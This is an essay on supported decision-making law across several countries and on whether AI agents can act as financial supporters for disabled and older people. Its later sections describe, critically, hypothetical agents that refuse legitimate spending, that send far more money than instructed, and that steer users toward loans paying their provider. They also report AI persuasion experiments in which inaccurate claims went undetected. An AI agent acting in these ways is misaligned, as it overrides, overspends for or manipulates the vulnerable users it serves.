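Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities binds the European Union and the states that have ratified the convention. The United States signed in 2009 but has never ratified it, so a disabled person in Ohio can't rely on the article against anyone. In Germany or Canada, the state would owe that person duties under the article, but the company that made their AI agent would not.

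A state must not interfere with people's legal capacity, and the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities also expects it to stop private persons and businesses from doing so. The committee applied a similar duty in a case about cash machines. Two blind customers of a Hungarian bank complained to the committee because they couldn't use the bank's machines without help. In 2013 it found that Hungary had breached Article 9, on accessibility, by failing to make sure that private banks served blind people properly. The complaint was against Hungary because the bank was not a party to the convention.

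A complaint about an AI agent would have to take the same route. If a company's agent locked out every user it flagged as possibly having dementia, those users might be able to sue the company under national discrimination or consumer law. If national law gave them no remedy, they could complain that the state had failed to protect them, provided it had accepted the committee's complaints procedure.

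The company could argue that blocking a payment leaves Ruth's legal capacity untouched, since her contract with the roofer is still valid. But the committee also looks at what happens in practice. Series and Nilsson report that it has criticised "de facto guardianship" in Kenya and Uganda, where families, without a court order, stop disabled relatives from making choices about marriage, buying food or renting a house. An agent that closed every route to Ruth's money would put her in much the same position, and a government that accepted the committee's reading would have good reason to regulate such an agent. A company could also voluntarily promise to follow its users' will and preferences, but Ruth could probably enforce that promise only if it were in her contract.

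## Supported decision-making in law and in practice

Article 12 obliges states to provide support with decisions but leaves them to work out what a supporter may do, for example when someone wants to borrow money for a car. Much support needs no law. Kohn (2021), in *Legislating Supported Decision-Making*, points out that nearly everyone asks others for help with decisions, and that professions such as investment advice and career counselling exist to give it. Elyn Saks, who has schizophrenia, consults her husband and closest friends about important decisions and has never had an official plan.

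Formal agreements are a newer form of supported decision-making. A person names a supporter in writing, and a statute sets out what the supporter may do and how banks, doctors and landlords must treat the document. Texas became the first US state to recognise such agreements in 2015, and its law is short enough to follow in full.

### A car loan in Texas

Suppose Luis, who is 26 and has an intellectual disability, gets a job at a warehouse that no bus reaches. He has a driving licence and has found a used car for $12,000, but he has trouble following loan documents. His aunt Elena has helped him with money since he left school.

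Under the Texas Legislature's *Supported Decision-Making Agreement Act* (2015), Luis chooses his own supporter. Elena only has to be an adult and agree. No court approves her, and nobody checks her criminal record or whether she understands interest rates. She and Luis must sign voluntarily in front of a notary or two witnesses aged fourteen or older. The standard form lists three areas (food, clothing and shelter; physical health; financial affairs), and Luis has to mark yes beside financial affairs if he wants help with the loan. Disability Rights Texas' *Supported Decision-Making Agreement* (2018), a sample version, advises them to speak to a lawyer before signing if they have questions.

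Under the agreement, Elena may help Luis get records that bear on a decision it covers, such as his bank statements and credit report, and she must keep them confidential. Luis can still get his records without her. The agreement doesn't give her free use of his bank account, but if she knows his banking password, she can see and do far more than it permits, and the bank won't notice that she is the one using the account.

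Next, she has to explain the options. Say the dealer offers a loan at 12% interest, which Luis could repay over six years at about $235 a month or over four years at about $316. The longer loan has lower payments, but Luis would repay about $16,900 in total instead of $15,200. Elena might write both totals on a sheet of paper, or suggest that Luis put $316 aside for two months to see whether he can live on the rest. The statute leaves the method to her. *Support for decision-making guidance in England*, a 2025 review, found that about a third of the resources it examined were for people with particular disabilities or conditions, most often learning disabilities. Research suggests that different conditions may call for different methods. For example, the two written totals might be enough for Luis, but Ruth might forget what they were for.

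Elena will influence Luis even if she tries not to. If she thinks he should buy a cheaper car, her opinion will affect which loans she brings up and how she describes them. Kohn expects that all supporters will have this kind of influence, because their own values shape what they consider relevant.

Luis signs the loan contract himself, and Elena owes the lender nothing unless she co-signs. The lender may well ask her to. Co-signing would make her liable if Luis stopped paying, which would give her a personal reason to prefer the smaller loan. Texas requires supporters to act "loyally and without self-interest", so it would be better for another relative to co-sign.

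Once the lender has a copy of the support agreement, it "shall rely on" it, and it is immune from lawsuits over anything it does in good faith in reliance on it. But the lender can still turn Luis down because he earns too little. As Kohn reads them, statutes like this one don't give disabled people a right to have others accept their decisions. They encourage acceptance by removing claims that the disabled person could otherwise have brought. A lender probably worries most that Luis will stop paying and a court will find that he never had the capacity to borrow. The act's immunity doesn't guarantee that the lender could then collect the debt.

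Either Luis or Elena can end the agreement at any time, and it can have an expiry date. It also ends if the state's protective services department finds that Elena has abused, neglected or exploited Luis, if a court holds her criminally liable for doing so, or if a guardian takes office. The loan continues after the agreement ends, so Luis could owe $235 a month for years after Elena, who explained the loan to him, stops being his supporter.

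### The other American laws

In March 2021, Kohn counted ten states and the District of Columbia with statutes that recognise support agreements. By April 2026, at least 24 states and the District had such statutes, according to *State Supported Decision-Making Laws and Court Decisions*. Open Minds' *Kansas Establishes Supported Decision-Making Agreements For Adults With Disabilities* reports that Kansas joined these states that month with a law that covers finances as well as housing and health care. Nine states, including Massachusetts and Michigan, had no law of any kind on supported decision-making.

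At least 18 states, many of which also have laws about supported decision-making agreements, require courts or petitioners to consider support before guardianship. These requirements may help Ruth more than a law about agreements, because they can protect her whether or not she has signed one. Kohn likens judging people's abilities when they have support to letting them wear their glasses for a driving-licence eye test.

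Some judges reached the same result without a statute. In 2013, a Virginia judge limited the guardianship of Jenny Hatch, a woman with Down syndrome, to one year, because after that she would make her decisions with support. Kohn cites seven New York cases between 2013 and 2019 in which judges found guardianship unnecessary or improper for people who had help, all before the state had a law on supported decision-making agreements. *State Guardianship Laws and Supported Decision-Making in the United States* (Martinis, 2021) reports that courts across the country have denied or ended guardianships for the same reason.

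### British Columbia's representatives

British Columbia's *Representation Agreement Act* (1996) predates the UN convention and distinguishes less sharply between helping someone decide and deciding for them. It lets an adult use a single document to authorise a representative to help with decisions about routine finances or to make those decisions.

Ruth could sign one even if she could no longer make a valid contract or manage her bills. Anyone judging whether she is able to sign must consider all relevant factors. The act's examples are whether she communicates a wish to have a representative, shows preferences and can express approval or disapproval of people, is aware that the representative may make decisions that affect her, and trusts the representative. This test is much easier to pass than one that requires her to explain a roofing loan. It lets people with serious impairments choose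 who helps them, but they could also choose a nephew who has spent six months working to gain their trust.

British Columbia's *Representation Agreement Regulation* (2001) limits what the representative can do with the adult's money. Routine finances include paying bills, moving money between accounts, investing, and selling a car. They don't include taking out a new loan, using the adult's credit card, guaranteeing someone else's debt, or buying or selling land. If Luis lived in Vancouver and Elena were his representative, she could make payments on a loan he already had when they signed the agreement, but she couldn't borrow the $12,000 for him. He could still borrow it himself if he was capable of making that contract.

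Gifts to charity have to fit the adult's means and past habits, and can't exceed 3% of taxable income in a year. If Ruth's taxable income were $24,000, the limit would be $720, so her representative could keep up the $50 a month she has always given her church. These rules are good because they let the representative maintain the adult's existing way of life and rule out most of the transactions that ruin people.

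The representative must consult Ruth and follow her current wishes "if it is reasonable to do so". If it isn't, the representative falls back on wishes she expressed while she was capable, then on her beliefs and values, and finally on her best interests. So a representative who thinks a wish is unreasonable can lawfully decide against it. Under the UN committee's reading of Article 12, this power makes the arrangement substituted decision-making, however often the representative does what Ruth asks.

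### Ireland, Peru and Colombia

Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, in force since April 2023, has three tiers. A decision-making *assistant* does roughly what Elena does in Texas. A *co-decision-maker* makes the decisions listed in the agreement jointly with the person. If Ruth had such an agreement with her sister covering loans, and signed for the roofer's loan by herself, her decision would be void. Her sister would have to go along with what Ruth wanted unless serious harm was reasonably foreseeable. Her sister couldn't refuse to sign because the interest rate was poor, but she probably could if the loan put Ruth in imminent danger of losing her house. In the third tier, a court finds that a person can't make certain decisions even with help, and appoints a *representative* to make them.

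The third tier has been used often. According to the Government of Ireland's *Minister of State Higgins welcomes Independent Report*, the state's Decision Support Service has registered over 7,000 arrangements. More than 5,000 are enduring powers of attorney, which people sign in advance in case they lose capacity, and over 2,000 are representation orders. The government gave no figures for arrangements with assistants or co-decision-makers, but these must be a small share of the total. The service registered 705 representation orders in 2024, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister Foley and Minister of State Naughton welcome the 2024 Annual Report*.

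The comparison is somewhat skewed against the lower tiers. Irish courts had to review everyone under the old wardship system, and many former wards needed a representative straight away. People who get informal help at home also don't register it. Even so, courts have so far appointed a great many substitute decision-makers under a law meant to encourage support.

In September 2018, Peru's Legislative Decree 1384 recognised the full legal capacity of disabled adults and ended guardianship for them. They can name supporters before a notary or a judge. A supporter can represent them only if they, or in some cases the judge, grant that power. If someone can't express a wish by any means, even after serious efforts to communicate, a judge can appoint a supporter, who must follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences.

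Peru's civil code still restricts the capacity of habitual drunkards, people addicted to drugs, spendthrifts and people who manage their property badly. It also restricts people in a coma who haven't named a supporter. A man can therefore still lose control of his family's money for gambling it away, but no longer for having dementia. This treats disabled people more equally, but it judges the gambler by the outcome of his decisions, the approach that the Law Commission criticised for penalising individuality.

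Colombia's Law 1996 of 2019 stopped courts from declaring disabled adults legally incapable. Its support agreements last at most five years, after which the person has to make a new one. They also bind the person more tightly than Texas agreements do. If Luis had a Colombian agreement covering loans and borrowed without using Elena's support, a court could annul the loan. That would protect him from a bad loan but also make lenders insist on seeing Elena. If someone cannot express a wish by any means, a judge can authorise a supporter to represent them, provided the supporter shows that the act reflects the best interpretation of what the person would want.

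| Law | Can the supporter make the decision? | Main checks on the supporter |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | Yes, on routine finances | Monitor, accounts, objections to a public official |
| Texas | No, but guardianship remains available | Duty of loyalty, reporting of abuse |
| Ireland, assistant | No | Complaints to the Decision Support Service |
| Ireland, co-decision-maker | Only jointly, with a right to refuse if serious harm is foreseeable | Registration, yearly reports |
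| Ireland, representative | Yes, within the court's order | Court review, yearly reports |
| Peru | Only if the person or a judge grants that power | Safeguards set when the support begins |
| Colombia | Only if the person or a judge grants that power | Five-year limit on agreements, court review of support a judge assigns |

### What the pilots found

Most of the evidence that supported decision-making works comes from small pilots with people who have intellectual disabilities. One in Massachusetts followed nine adults in the mid-2010s. Its evaluators, from the Human Services Research Institute, reported that participants became more confident and that the people around them respected their decisions. The pilot showed that support agreements are possible, but with nine volunteers and no comparison group, it couldn't show how the same people would have done without them.

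Christine Bigby and colleagues reviewed Australian pilots run between 2010 and 2015 and found similar benefits. Most participants had mild intellectual disabilities, and the organisers had trouble finding supporters for socially isolated people. The evaluations weren't rigorous enough to support firm conclusions about outcomes or costs.

Supported decision-making can require training as well as a supporter. According to an account that Kohn cites, training in a Bulgarian pilot took longer because many participants had recently left institutions where they had no social contacts and no chance to make even the simplest decisions. Organisers of a New York project concluded that people with intellectual disabilities need systematic teaching in how to make decisions. Elena might need teaching too, since researchers worry that supporters underestimate the people they help. She may also have trouble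 finding written guidance she can use. The UCLA Center for Health Policy Research's *More online resources needed for Californians with disabilities* reports that only 21.4% of the support materials its researchers reviewed were available in a language other than English.

Two recent systematic reviews add evidence from mental health care. Francis, Johnson and Wilson (2024), in *Supported decision‐making interventions in mental healthcare*, screened 5,137 articles to identify barriers to involving patients in planning their treatment. Francis, Hazelton and Wilson (2024), in *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare*, looked at the outcomes of involving them. Both concern treatment decisions, where a professional is usually in the room and the patient's savings are not at stake, so their findings can't be carried over to financial decisions such as taking out a car loan.

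Evidence on money is much scarcer. In 2013, Kohn and two co-authors called for research to test what supported decision-making achieves, and a 2019 book by leading researchers in the field reported knowing of no such published study. Kohn wrote in 2021 that the complaint still held. A useful study would compare the overdrafts, missed bills, fraud losses and debts of people who have support agreements with those of similar people who don't, and would record any money that went to the supporters. Without such figures, the claim that support protects people's finances is a reasonable guess.

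The officials who oversee these laws also often lack basic data. The Commonwealth of Virginia's *Annual Report on Supported Decision-Making Agreements* (2025) repeats recommendations from a 2022 working group, including looking for other sources of data and clarifying the responsibilities of each party to an agreement. Researchers are still developing ways to measure support. *Supported Decision‐Making Inventory*, a 2026 study, tests Catalan and Spanish versions of a questionnaire, five years after Spain reformed its law to favour support.

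Some indirect evidence favours support. Psychologists have long found that people who feel in control of their lives tend to be healthier and happier, and Kohn expects support to increase that feeling even when it doesn't lead to better decisions. Hamilton, in *Supported Decision-making as an Alternative to Guardianship*, an overview from the National Center for State Courts, concludes that early research shows benefits, with some concerns. That conclusion is fair for benefits to confidence and involvement.

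### How a supporter can take control

Kohn favours supported decision-making but thinks most US statutes on it make it dangerous. She argues that these statutes give new powers to supporters and new immunities to banks and doctors, but give disabled people almost nothing, because they were already free to ask for help.

She thinks the worst provisions are those that let a supporter enforce a decision alone. Alaska, Delaware and Nevada had such provisions when she wrote. She imagines a supporter who dislikes one of the person's friends and keeps bringing it up. After a quarrel, the person says he doesn't want to see the friend again. The supporter then blocks the friend's number, tells the friend to stay away, and never raises the subject again.

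The same thing could happen with money. Suppose Elena thinks Luis should lend her son $2,000. She mentions it every Sunday, and Luis says no for two months, then says yes because he is tired of being asked. Elena tells the bank that afternoon. By Monday Luis has changed his mind, but nobody asks him again. The bank has dealt only with a helpful aunt who has a signed form, so it can't know that Luis refused eight times before agreeing.

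A conservator would at least have had to post a bond, list Luis's property and report to a court every year. Kohn compares support agreements to durable powers of attorney, which people have abused so widely that lawyers call them a "license to steal". Support agreements may be riskier, because signing one requires no particular level of capacity and most of the states she studied didn't hold supporters to a trustee's strict duty of loyalty. North Dakota protected supporters from claims of ordinary negligence.

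Ending an agreement can also be difficult. Under the Alaska law Kohn describes, Luis would have to end it in front of two witnesses or a notary and then notify Elena in person, by certified mail or electronically. If he needs help with paperwork, he might need Elena's help to do this. Even after the agreement ended, she could keep showing people her copy.

Kohn also reports that a woman with an intellectual disability feared that if her state passed such a law, doctors and others would stop listening to her unless she brought a supporter. Similarly, a bank could easily start requiring a document that was meant to help people borrow.

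She argues that the laws are popular because they suit several groups at once: families gain authority, disability advocates get an alternative to professional guardians, and conservatives get lower public spending and less interference in the family. She also accuses the laws' proponents of comparing guardianship as it is practised with support as they imagine it. That criticism is correct, but it partly applies to her own argument, which rests mainly on what the statutes permit. Nobody has counted how often supporters or guardians steal.

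### Safeguards against supporters

In British Columbia, the adult names a second person, called a *monitor*, to check on the representative. The monitor may visit the adult. If the representative seems to be breaking the rules, they must hand over the accounts and answer the monitor's questions. If the monitor is still suspicious, they must tell the Public Guardian and Trustee, a provincial official who can investigate and go to court. Anyone else can raise an objection with that official about abuse or undue pressure. If a required monitor dies or resigns, the representative's authority stops until there is a new monitor or a court decides that none is needed.

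The monitor requirement is the strongest safeguard in any of these laws, and it costs the state very little. Strangely, it doesn't apply when the representative is the adult's husband or wife, although a spouse can empty an account as easily as any other relative can. An adult can also do without a monitor by naming two representatives who must agree on everything, which should at least make theft harder to hide.

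Texas relies on the duty of loyalty. Kohn calls this the most meaningful right in any of the statutes she reviewed, because Luis could sue Elena over the $2,000 without first proving that she owed him loyalty. Some advocates oppose the duty because they fear it would scare off relatives. Perhaps it would deter a few, but a relative who won't promise to put Luis's interests first is a poor choice to help him with a loan. The duty's weakness is that, to enforce it, Luis has to discover the problem, find a lawyer and sue his aunt.

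It is difficult to exclude everyone with a conflict of interest. British Columbia bars the adult's paid caregivers, and staff of the facility where the adult lives, unless they are the adult's child, parent or spouse. A likely heir may serve, and under the act an expected inheritance is not in itself a conflict of interest. It is still a conflict in practice, because Ruth's son will inherit less if she spends more on bingo. But banning heirs would rule out most of the people Ruth trusts, so it makes more sense to let them serve and have somebody else read the accounts.

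In Texas, anyone who knows about an agreement and has cause to believe that the supporter is abusing, neglecting or exploiting the person must report it to the state. Kohn objects that such duties make it harder for disabled people to talk in confidence to a doctor, lawyer or priest. The duty is also hard to reconcile with the Texas rule that others must rely on the agreement, because that rule has no exceptions. A bank clerk who suspected Elena would have to report her and, on a literal reading, keep relying on the agreement. North Dakota and the District of Columbia avoid this conflict by dropping the duty to rely when there is good reason to suspect abuse.

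Kohn would prefer agreements that have no legal force. Luis and Elena would still discuss what help he wants and write it down, and he could still show the agreement to a lender. Kohn quotes a letter from a man in Massachusetts who valued his agreement as "a paper to show other people", though it had no legal effect there. But his letter asked legislators to give it legal effect. Advocates argue that without legal status, bankers will keep refusing disabled customers for fear of lawsuits.

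Much of this disagreement would go away if agreements had legal status but did not let supporters act alone. Kohn suggests something close to this for states that insist on legal status, with agreements enforceable only in the person's presence or with their explicit consent. A lender could let Elena help explain the loan, then ask Luis himself to consent. That would take a minute and would have stopped the $2,000 from leaving his account on Monday.

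### People with advanced dementia

Asking the person for approval works for Luis. Suppose that, years from now, Ruth has advanced dementia. She no longer speaks in sentences or recognises a bank statement, but she smiles when her sister arrives and pushes away food she dislikes. Her nursing home fees are due, and her car is rusting in the drive.

Scholars disagree about how far supported decision-making can help people with dementia. Terry Carney, an Australian legal scholar, doubts that it remains feasible as dementia progresses, and expects people to use support at first and depend more on substitute decision-makers later. Megan Wright, an American legal scholar, thinks it fits the preferences and interests of people with dementia and wants it widely adopted. Research can't yet settle the matter. *Priorities for supported decision‐making with persons with dementia identified by lived experts*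 (Sussman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) drew on two focus groups, one of three people with dementia and one of eight family members. Groups that small can suggest what to study, but they can't show whether support works, especially for people too ill to take part.

Ruth can still make some decisions. Kohn notes that even people with severe dementia may be able to choose whom to see, what to wear and how to spend money they don't need for essentials. Her sister could take her to the gift shop with $20 and let her point to what she wants. Paying the nursing home is different, because nobody could discover Ruth's view about invoices by watching her.

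The statutes differ on this. A British Columbia agreement that Ruth signed earlier would stay in force, and her representative could pay the home and sell the car. Texas created its agreements for people who are not incapacitated under its guardianship law, so in Texas her family would need a power of attorney or a guardian. In Ireland, a court could appoint a representative.

Michael Bach and Lana Kerzner, two Canadian writers on disability law, proposed three kinds of decision-making status in *A New Paradigm for Protecting Autonomy and the Right to Legal Capacity* (2010). Nobody would lose legal capacity under any of them. A person with *independent* status understands the decision alone or with ordinary help. A person has *supported* status if at least one other person knows them well enough to recognise what they intend and explain it to others. If nobody can do that, the person has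 *facilitated* status, and a facilitator makes the decision, guided by any evidence of what the person would want.

Ruth needs to do much less to have supported status than to pass a capacity test. If she pushes the car keys into her niece's hand at every visit, a sister who has known her for seventy years might reasonably conclude that she wants her niece to have the car, while a stranger would see only confusion. Ruth's status therefore depends partly on who is around her. She could lose it when her sister dies, even if her own condition does not change, and regain it if a care worker got to know her.

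This gives people a reason to look for Ruth's wishes before deciding for her, which a finding of incapacity doesn't. It is also open to abuse, because the niece can interpret the keys too. Anyone who claims to understand Ruth should have to explain their interpretation to someone who gains nothing from it, especially if they would receive a car as a result.

Facilitated status is harder to distinguish from guardianship, because somebody else decides and Ruth may not have chosen that person. Bach and Kerzner would say that she keeps her legal capacity and that the facilitator is bound by what she would want. But a conservator under the 2017 uniform act is also bound by what she would want in most cases. In practice, facilitated status differs because it covers particular decisions and carries no judgment that Ruth is incapable, so it should be easier to leave.

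The proposal helps least when nobody knows anything about the person, such as a man found with advanced dementia and no papers, relatives or friends. A facilitator has no evidence of his wishes to interpret, and will in practice choose whatever seems good for him. British Columbia's act explicitly requires a representative to act in an adult's best interests when the adult's wishes, beliefs and values are all unknown.

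## Whether an AI agent can serve as a supporter

If an AI agent had paid that man's bills for ten years, it would have facts about him that no living person knew, such as the $30 he sent to a dog shelter every Christmas. An AI agent may soon be the best-informed supporter available to people who have outlived their families or lost touch with them. But a supporter needs more than knowledge, since a nephew who is after Ruth's savings may also know her habits well.

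### Can software be a supporter in law?

Texas defines a supporter as an adult, and Ireland requires decision-making assistants to be at least eighteen, so an AI agent can't hold either role. Colombia's Law 1996, however, lets a person name a company as a supporter, so an AI company could perhaps become a user's formal supporter there and do the work through its agent. The only organisations that Peru's civil code allows as supporters are public institutions and registered non-profits. Peru's legislators were probably not thinking of software, but their rule would exclude for-profit AI companies, which have the strongest reason to steer users' decisions.

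Contract law treats AI agents in much the same way. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, explains that an AI agent has no legal personality in European law and is only a means of expressing somebody else's will. The user is bound by what the agent does within the authority they gave it, and generally not beyond that.

Luis can ask an agent for help without a statute, just as he could ask a cousin. Elena could also use an agent to prepare the sheet with the two loan totals, and she would still be responsible for what was on it. But Elena must be loyal to Luis and keep his records confidential because she signed an agreement under the Texas act. If an agent replaced her without such an agreement, it would owe him nothing under that act, and its provider would owe him only what its contract and other laws require.

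The UN has given governments little guidance on whether an AI agent can serve as a supporter. Gerard Quinn, then its independent expert on disability rights, wrote a report on AI for the Human Rights Council, *Rights of persons with disabilities* (2021). Only one of its 83 numbered paragraphs discusses Article 12. In it, Quinn says that consent must be informed and real, and warns about systems that profile disabled people without their knowledge. He doesn't consider whether AI could support someone's decisions or take them over, partly because he finished the report a year before ChatGPT came out and was mainly concerned with discrimination in areas such as hiring and insurance. He did call for research on AI in financial services, and he urged the committee that monitors the convention to write a general comment on AI.

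### A supporter's five tasks

A supporter may help someone gather, understand and weigh information, then communicate a decision and carry it out. Researchers have hardly studied AI agents that give disabled people this kind of help with their finances, so most of the evidence comes from related subjects.

Agents are probably best at gathering information. With a read-only link, an agent can fetch Luis's balances and transactions in seconds and check them again every morning. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law in the UK, describes an imaginary shopping and finance agent that tracks spending, flags unused subscriptions and looks for cheaper insurance and broadband. The CMA also points out that such an agent might see only some of the relevant data, or search only part of a market, without telling the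 user. Elena knows that Luis owes his brother $400 and that the warehouse cuts his shifts in January. Neither fact is in his bank records, so an agent helping him with the car loan has to ask.

Explaining is harder to judge, because a fluent explanation may not improve someone's understanding. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in written conversations about British policy. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while championship debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, people's ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100. But people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. So if Luis says an explanation was helpful, that is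 weak evidence that he understood it. The agent should ask him to explain in his own words what happens if he misses a payment.

Some older software has helped disabled people weigh choices. *Technologies to support self-determination for people with intellectual disability and ASD* (Laronze, Landuran and N'Kaoua, 2025) describes a program for adults with Down syndrome called "It's my life! I choose it". It starts with exercises on what a choice is, then asks about the user's life so far and what matters to them, and then about their plans for work, housing and relationships. Afterwards, users described richer plans, felt more self-determined and worried less. These results come from comparing the same people before and after the program, so some of the gain may have come from the attention they received.

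In a second trial, people with intellectual disabilities spent six months with a home system that gave reminders, monitored the front door and simplified their email, while a control group played games on a tablet. The people with the home system improved more on average in household skills, self-determination and quality of life. Neither trial tested an AI agent or measured how people handled loans or savings. The first program's order of questions would still suit an agent, because the sensible loan for Luis depends on whether he wants the car mainly to keep his job or mainly to see his friends.

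Laronze and colleagues mention communication aids that turn a pressed picture into a spoken message. A language model can add much more. If Luis types "car broke want money back", it can write the dealer a polite four-paragraph letter with the date of sale and a deadline for a reply. The dealer will then assume that Luis knows what he has threatened. Before sending the letter, an agent should read it back to him in words he uses himself, and it should show him any offer the dealer makes in return.

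An agent has far more power than Elena to carry out a decision. Her agreement gives her no access to Luis's bank account, and Luis gives the lender his answer himself. If an agent handles the whole loan, the same software describes the options, records his answer and sends the money, and nobody else is present to notice if he has misunderstood. The CMA warns that language models sometimes make up information, which does more harm when they can also act on it. The simplest precaution is for Luis to give his final approval on the bank's own page, where the bank states the amount and the payee.

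Consumer Reports' *Consumer Agency and Control*, part of the US consumer organisation's proposed standard for AI financial products, would require a product to tell users when it moves from advice to a transaction and to get their explicit confirmation. Open-ended permissions would expire unless the user renewed them. Users could see a log of everything the agent had done, pause it without losing their account, and dispute its actions within a fixed time. These are good rules for any supporter, but companies are free to ignore them.

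### What older people and caregivers want

Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, showed storyboards of possible future agents to 16 healthy older adults and to nine older people with memory problems, each paired with the relative who cared for them. Most were on low incomes. The healthy participants worried that having an agent at home might make them more likely to develop dementia. But they also wanted an agent that already knew them well to be available as soon as their memory began to fail.

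Both wishes are understandable, but an agent can't get to know someone well without working with them for a while. New technology is also harder to learn once memory has begun to fail. If Ruth wants help at eighty-five from an agent that has learned how she likes to spend money, she probably has to start using it at seventy-five, when she doesn't need it.

The participants who already had memory problems were more welcoming. They hoped an agent would make them less of a burden, and some thought an agent that knew them well could speak up for them when they no longer could. Their caregivers also saw benefits but worried about the agent's role and its access to personal information. In earlier research that Chang and colleagues cite, professional caregivers considered technology a good solution for managing money, but not for providing company.

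The study is based on 25 interviews about imaginary products, so it can't predict how people would react to an agent that refused to pay their roofer. It does show that some of the people who might most need protection are asking for an advocate, which in Ruth's case would mean an agent that argues for what she wants, including to her family.

### Whose side the agent is on

An agent could do all five tasks well and still be a bad supporter, because its provider might earn more from one answer than from another. Suppose Luis asks it where to borrow the $12,000 over six years. A credit union offers 10% interest. A finance company offers 12% and pays the agent's provider $300 for every borrower it sends. The finance company's loan would cost Luis about $885 more. The agent can steer him toward that loan without lying, by listing the finance company first, mentioning its quick approval, and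 pointing out that the credit union requires a membership form.

The CMA calls this the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant", and adds that the steering is harder to see the more closely an agent tailors its suggestions to one person. Ordinary British consumer law already covers much of this. In the CMA's view, an agent that steers, pressures or misleads consumers against their economic interests likely breaks the law. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says businesses are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. According to the CMA, the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators followed this on 30 October 2026 with a joint statement on how existing rules apply to personal agents.

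In *Who Does the Agent Work For?*, Bob Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, tells bank executives that the agent does not work for the consumer, because the AI company that runs it is collecting the data and taking over the customer relationship. Bankers have an obvious interest in believing this, but Hedges also warns that an agent built to maximise a bank's cross-selling and fees would deserve no more trust.

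One response is to impose a legal duty of loyalty. Investment advisers and trustees are *fiduciaries*, who must put the client's interests ahead of their own. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies that hold personal data as "information fiduciaries" with similar duties. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of such companies already owe duties to shareholders, who want the profits that disloyalty brings. This objection is strong against a company that depends on advertising but weaker against a provider whose only income is the user's subscription, and a loyalty rule could push companies towards the subscription model.

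A ban on payments from the sellers an agent recommends would protect Luis better than disclosure and be easier to check. Disclosure is less demanding, and the CMA's suggested safeguards include training agents to reveal their incentives and affiliations. But disclosure did little for the conservator's clients in Ventura County, where the judge approved the payments anyway, and Luis is less able than a judge to act on a line of small print.

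Consumer Reports proposes that products not upsell to users who show signs of financial distress or vulnerability. Wrongly flagging a user as vulnerable does little harm, because the user only misses a sales pitch. But the agent would have to check every user for signs of vulnerability, and would then hold a list of people whom a less scrupulous company would want to contact. It would be safer not to let agents upsell to anyone whose money they manage.

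### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

In the United States, many disputes between customers and banks are decided under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts. It protects Ruth against *unauthorised* transfers, meaning those that someone else starts without actual authority and that bring her no benefit. If a thief takes her debit card and she tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, she loses at most $50. If she takes longer, she can lose up to $500, and more if she also ignores her statements for over sixty days.

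This protection has an exception. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if Ruth gave the person who made it her card, password or other means of access, unless she has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Under the official commentary, this holds even if a relative or co-worker goes beyond what the customer allowed. Suppose Ruth gives an agent her password and tells it to pay the roofer $900, and it sends $9,000. If the same rule applies to AI agents, the bank does not have to cover any of her loss.

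Whether it applies is uncertain, because the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation. A court might say that the AI company made the transfer, using a password Ruth gave it, or that Ruth made the transfer herself with a faulty tool. She would probably lose to the bank either way. She would have a much better claim if a criminal hijacked the agent, since she never gave the criminal anything.

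Banks can't settle the matter entirely through their terms, because the statute behind Regulation E bars customers from waiving the rights it gives them. A clause that treats an agent's requests as Ruth's own therefore can't remove protection she would otherwise have. Where she has no such protection, she would have to pursue the agent's provider, whose terms may assign the risk to her. European law protects her better on this point. According to Rida, when an agent exceeds clear instructions, the user is generally not bound, and anyone harmed can bring a claim against the tool's provider under contract law or under product liability rules that now cover software.

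Who pays for an agent's mistakes will also affect how the agent treats its users. A provider that never pays has little reason to make its agent check the roofer's bank details, but one that pays for every bad transfer and never for a wrongful refusal will build an agent that refuses too much. Ruth's bingo spending would be among the first things it refused. It would be fairer to make the provider liable when its agent departs from an instruction or fails to mention a danger it has detected. Ruth would then bear the loss from a payment she confirmed after a clear warning.

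### How easily an agent could change someone's mind

Supporters influence the people they help, as Kohn observed of human supporters. Influence becomes undue when pressure, deception or manipulation means the decision is no longer the person's own. This is a concern for AI agents because recent experiments show that AI can be very persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

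| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Championship debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

No individual persuader in the first two experiments beat the AI's average. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

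In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers. Compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, the fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI raised it by about 21p. People are freer with a £1 windfall than with their savings, so it doesn't follow that an AI could triple what Ruth gives to her church.

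These effects mostly wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and about four and a half months after the donation experiment, the AI had no detectable effect on a new decision to give. That is more reassuring about politics, where people have months to reconsider before they vote, than about payments. If an agent talks Ruth into a ten-year loan, she will still owe the money after she changes her mind.

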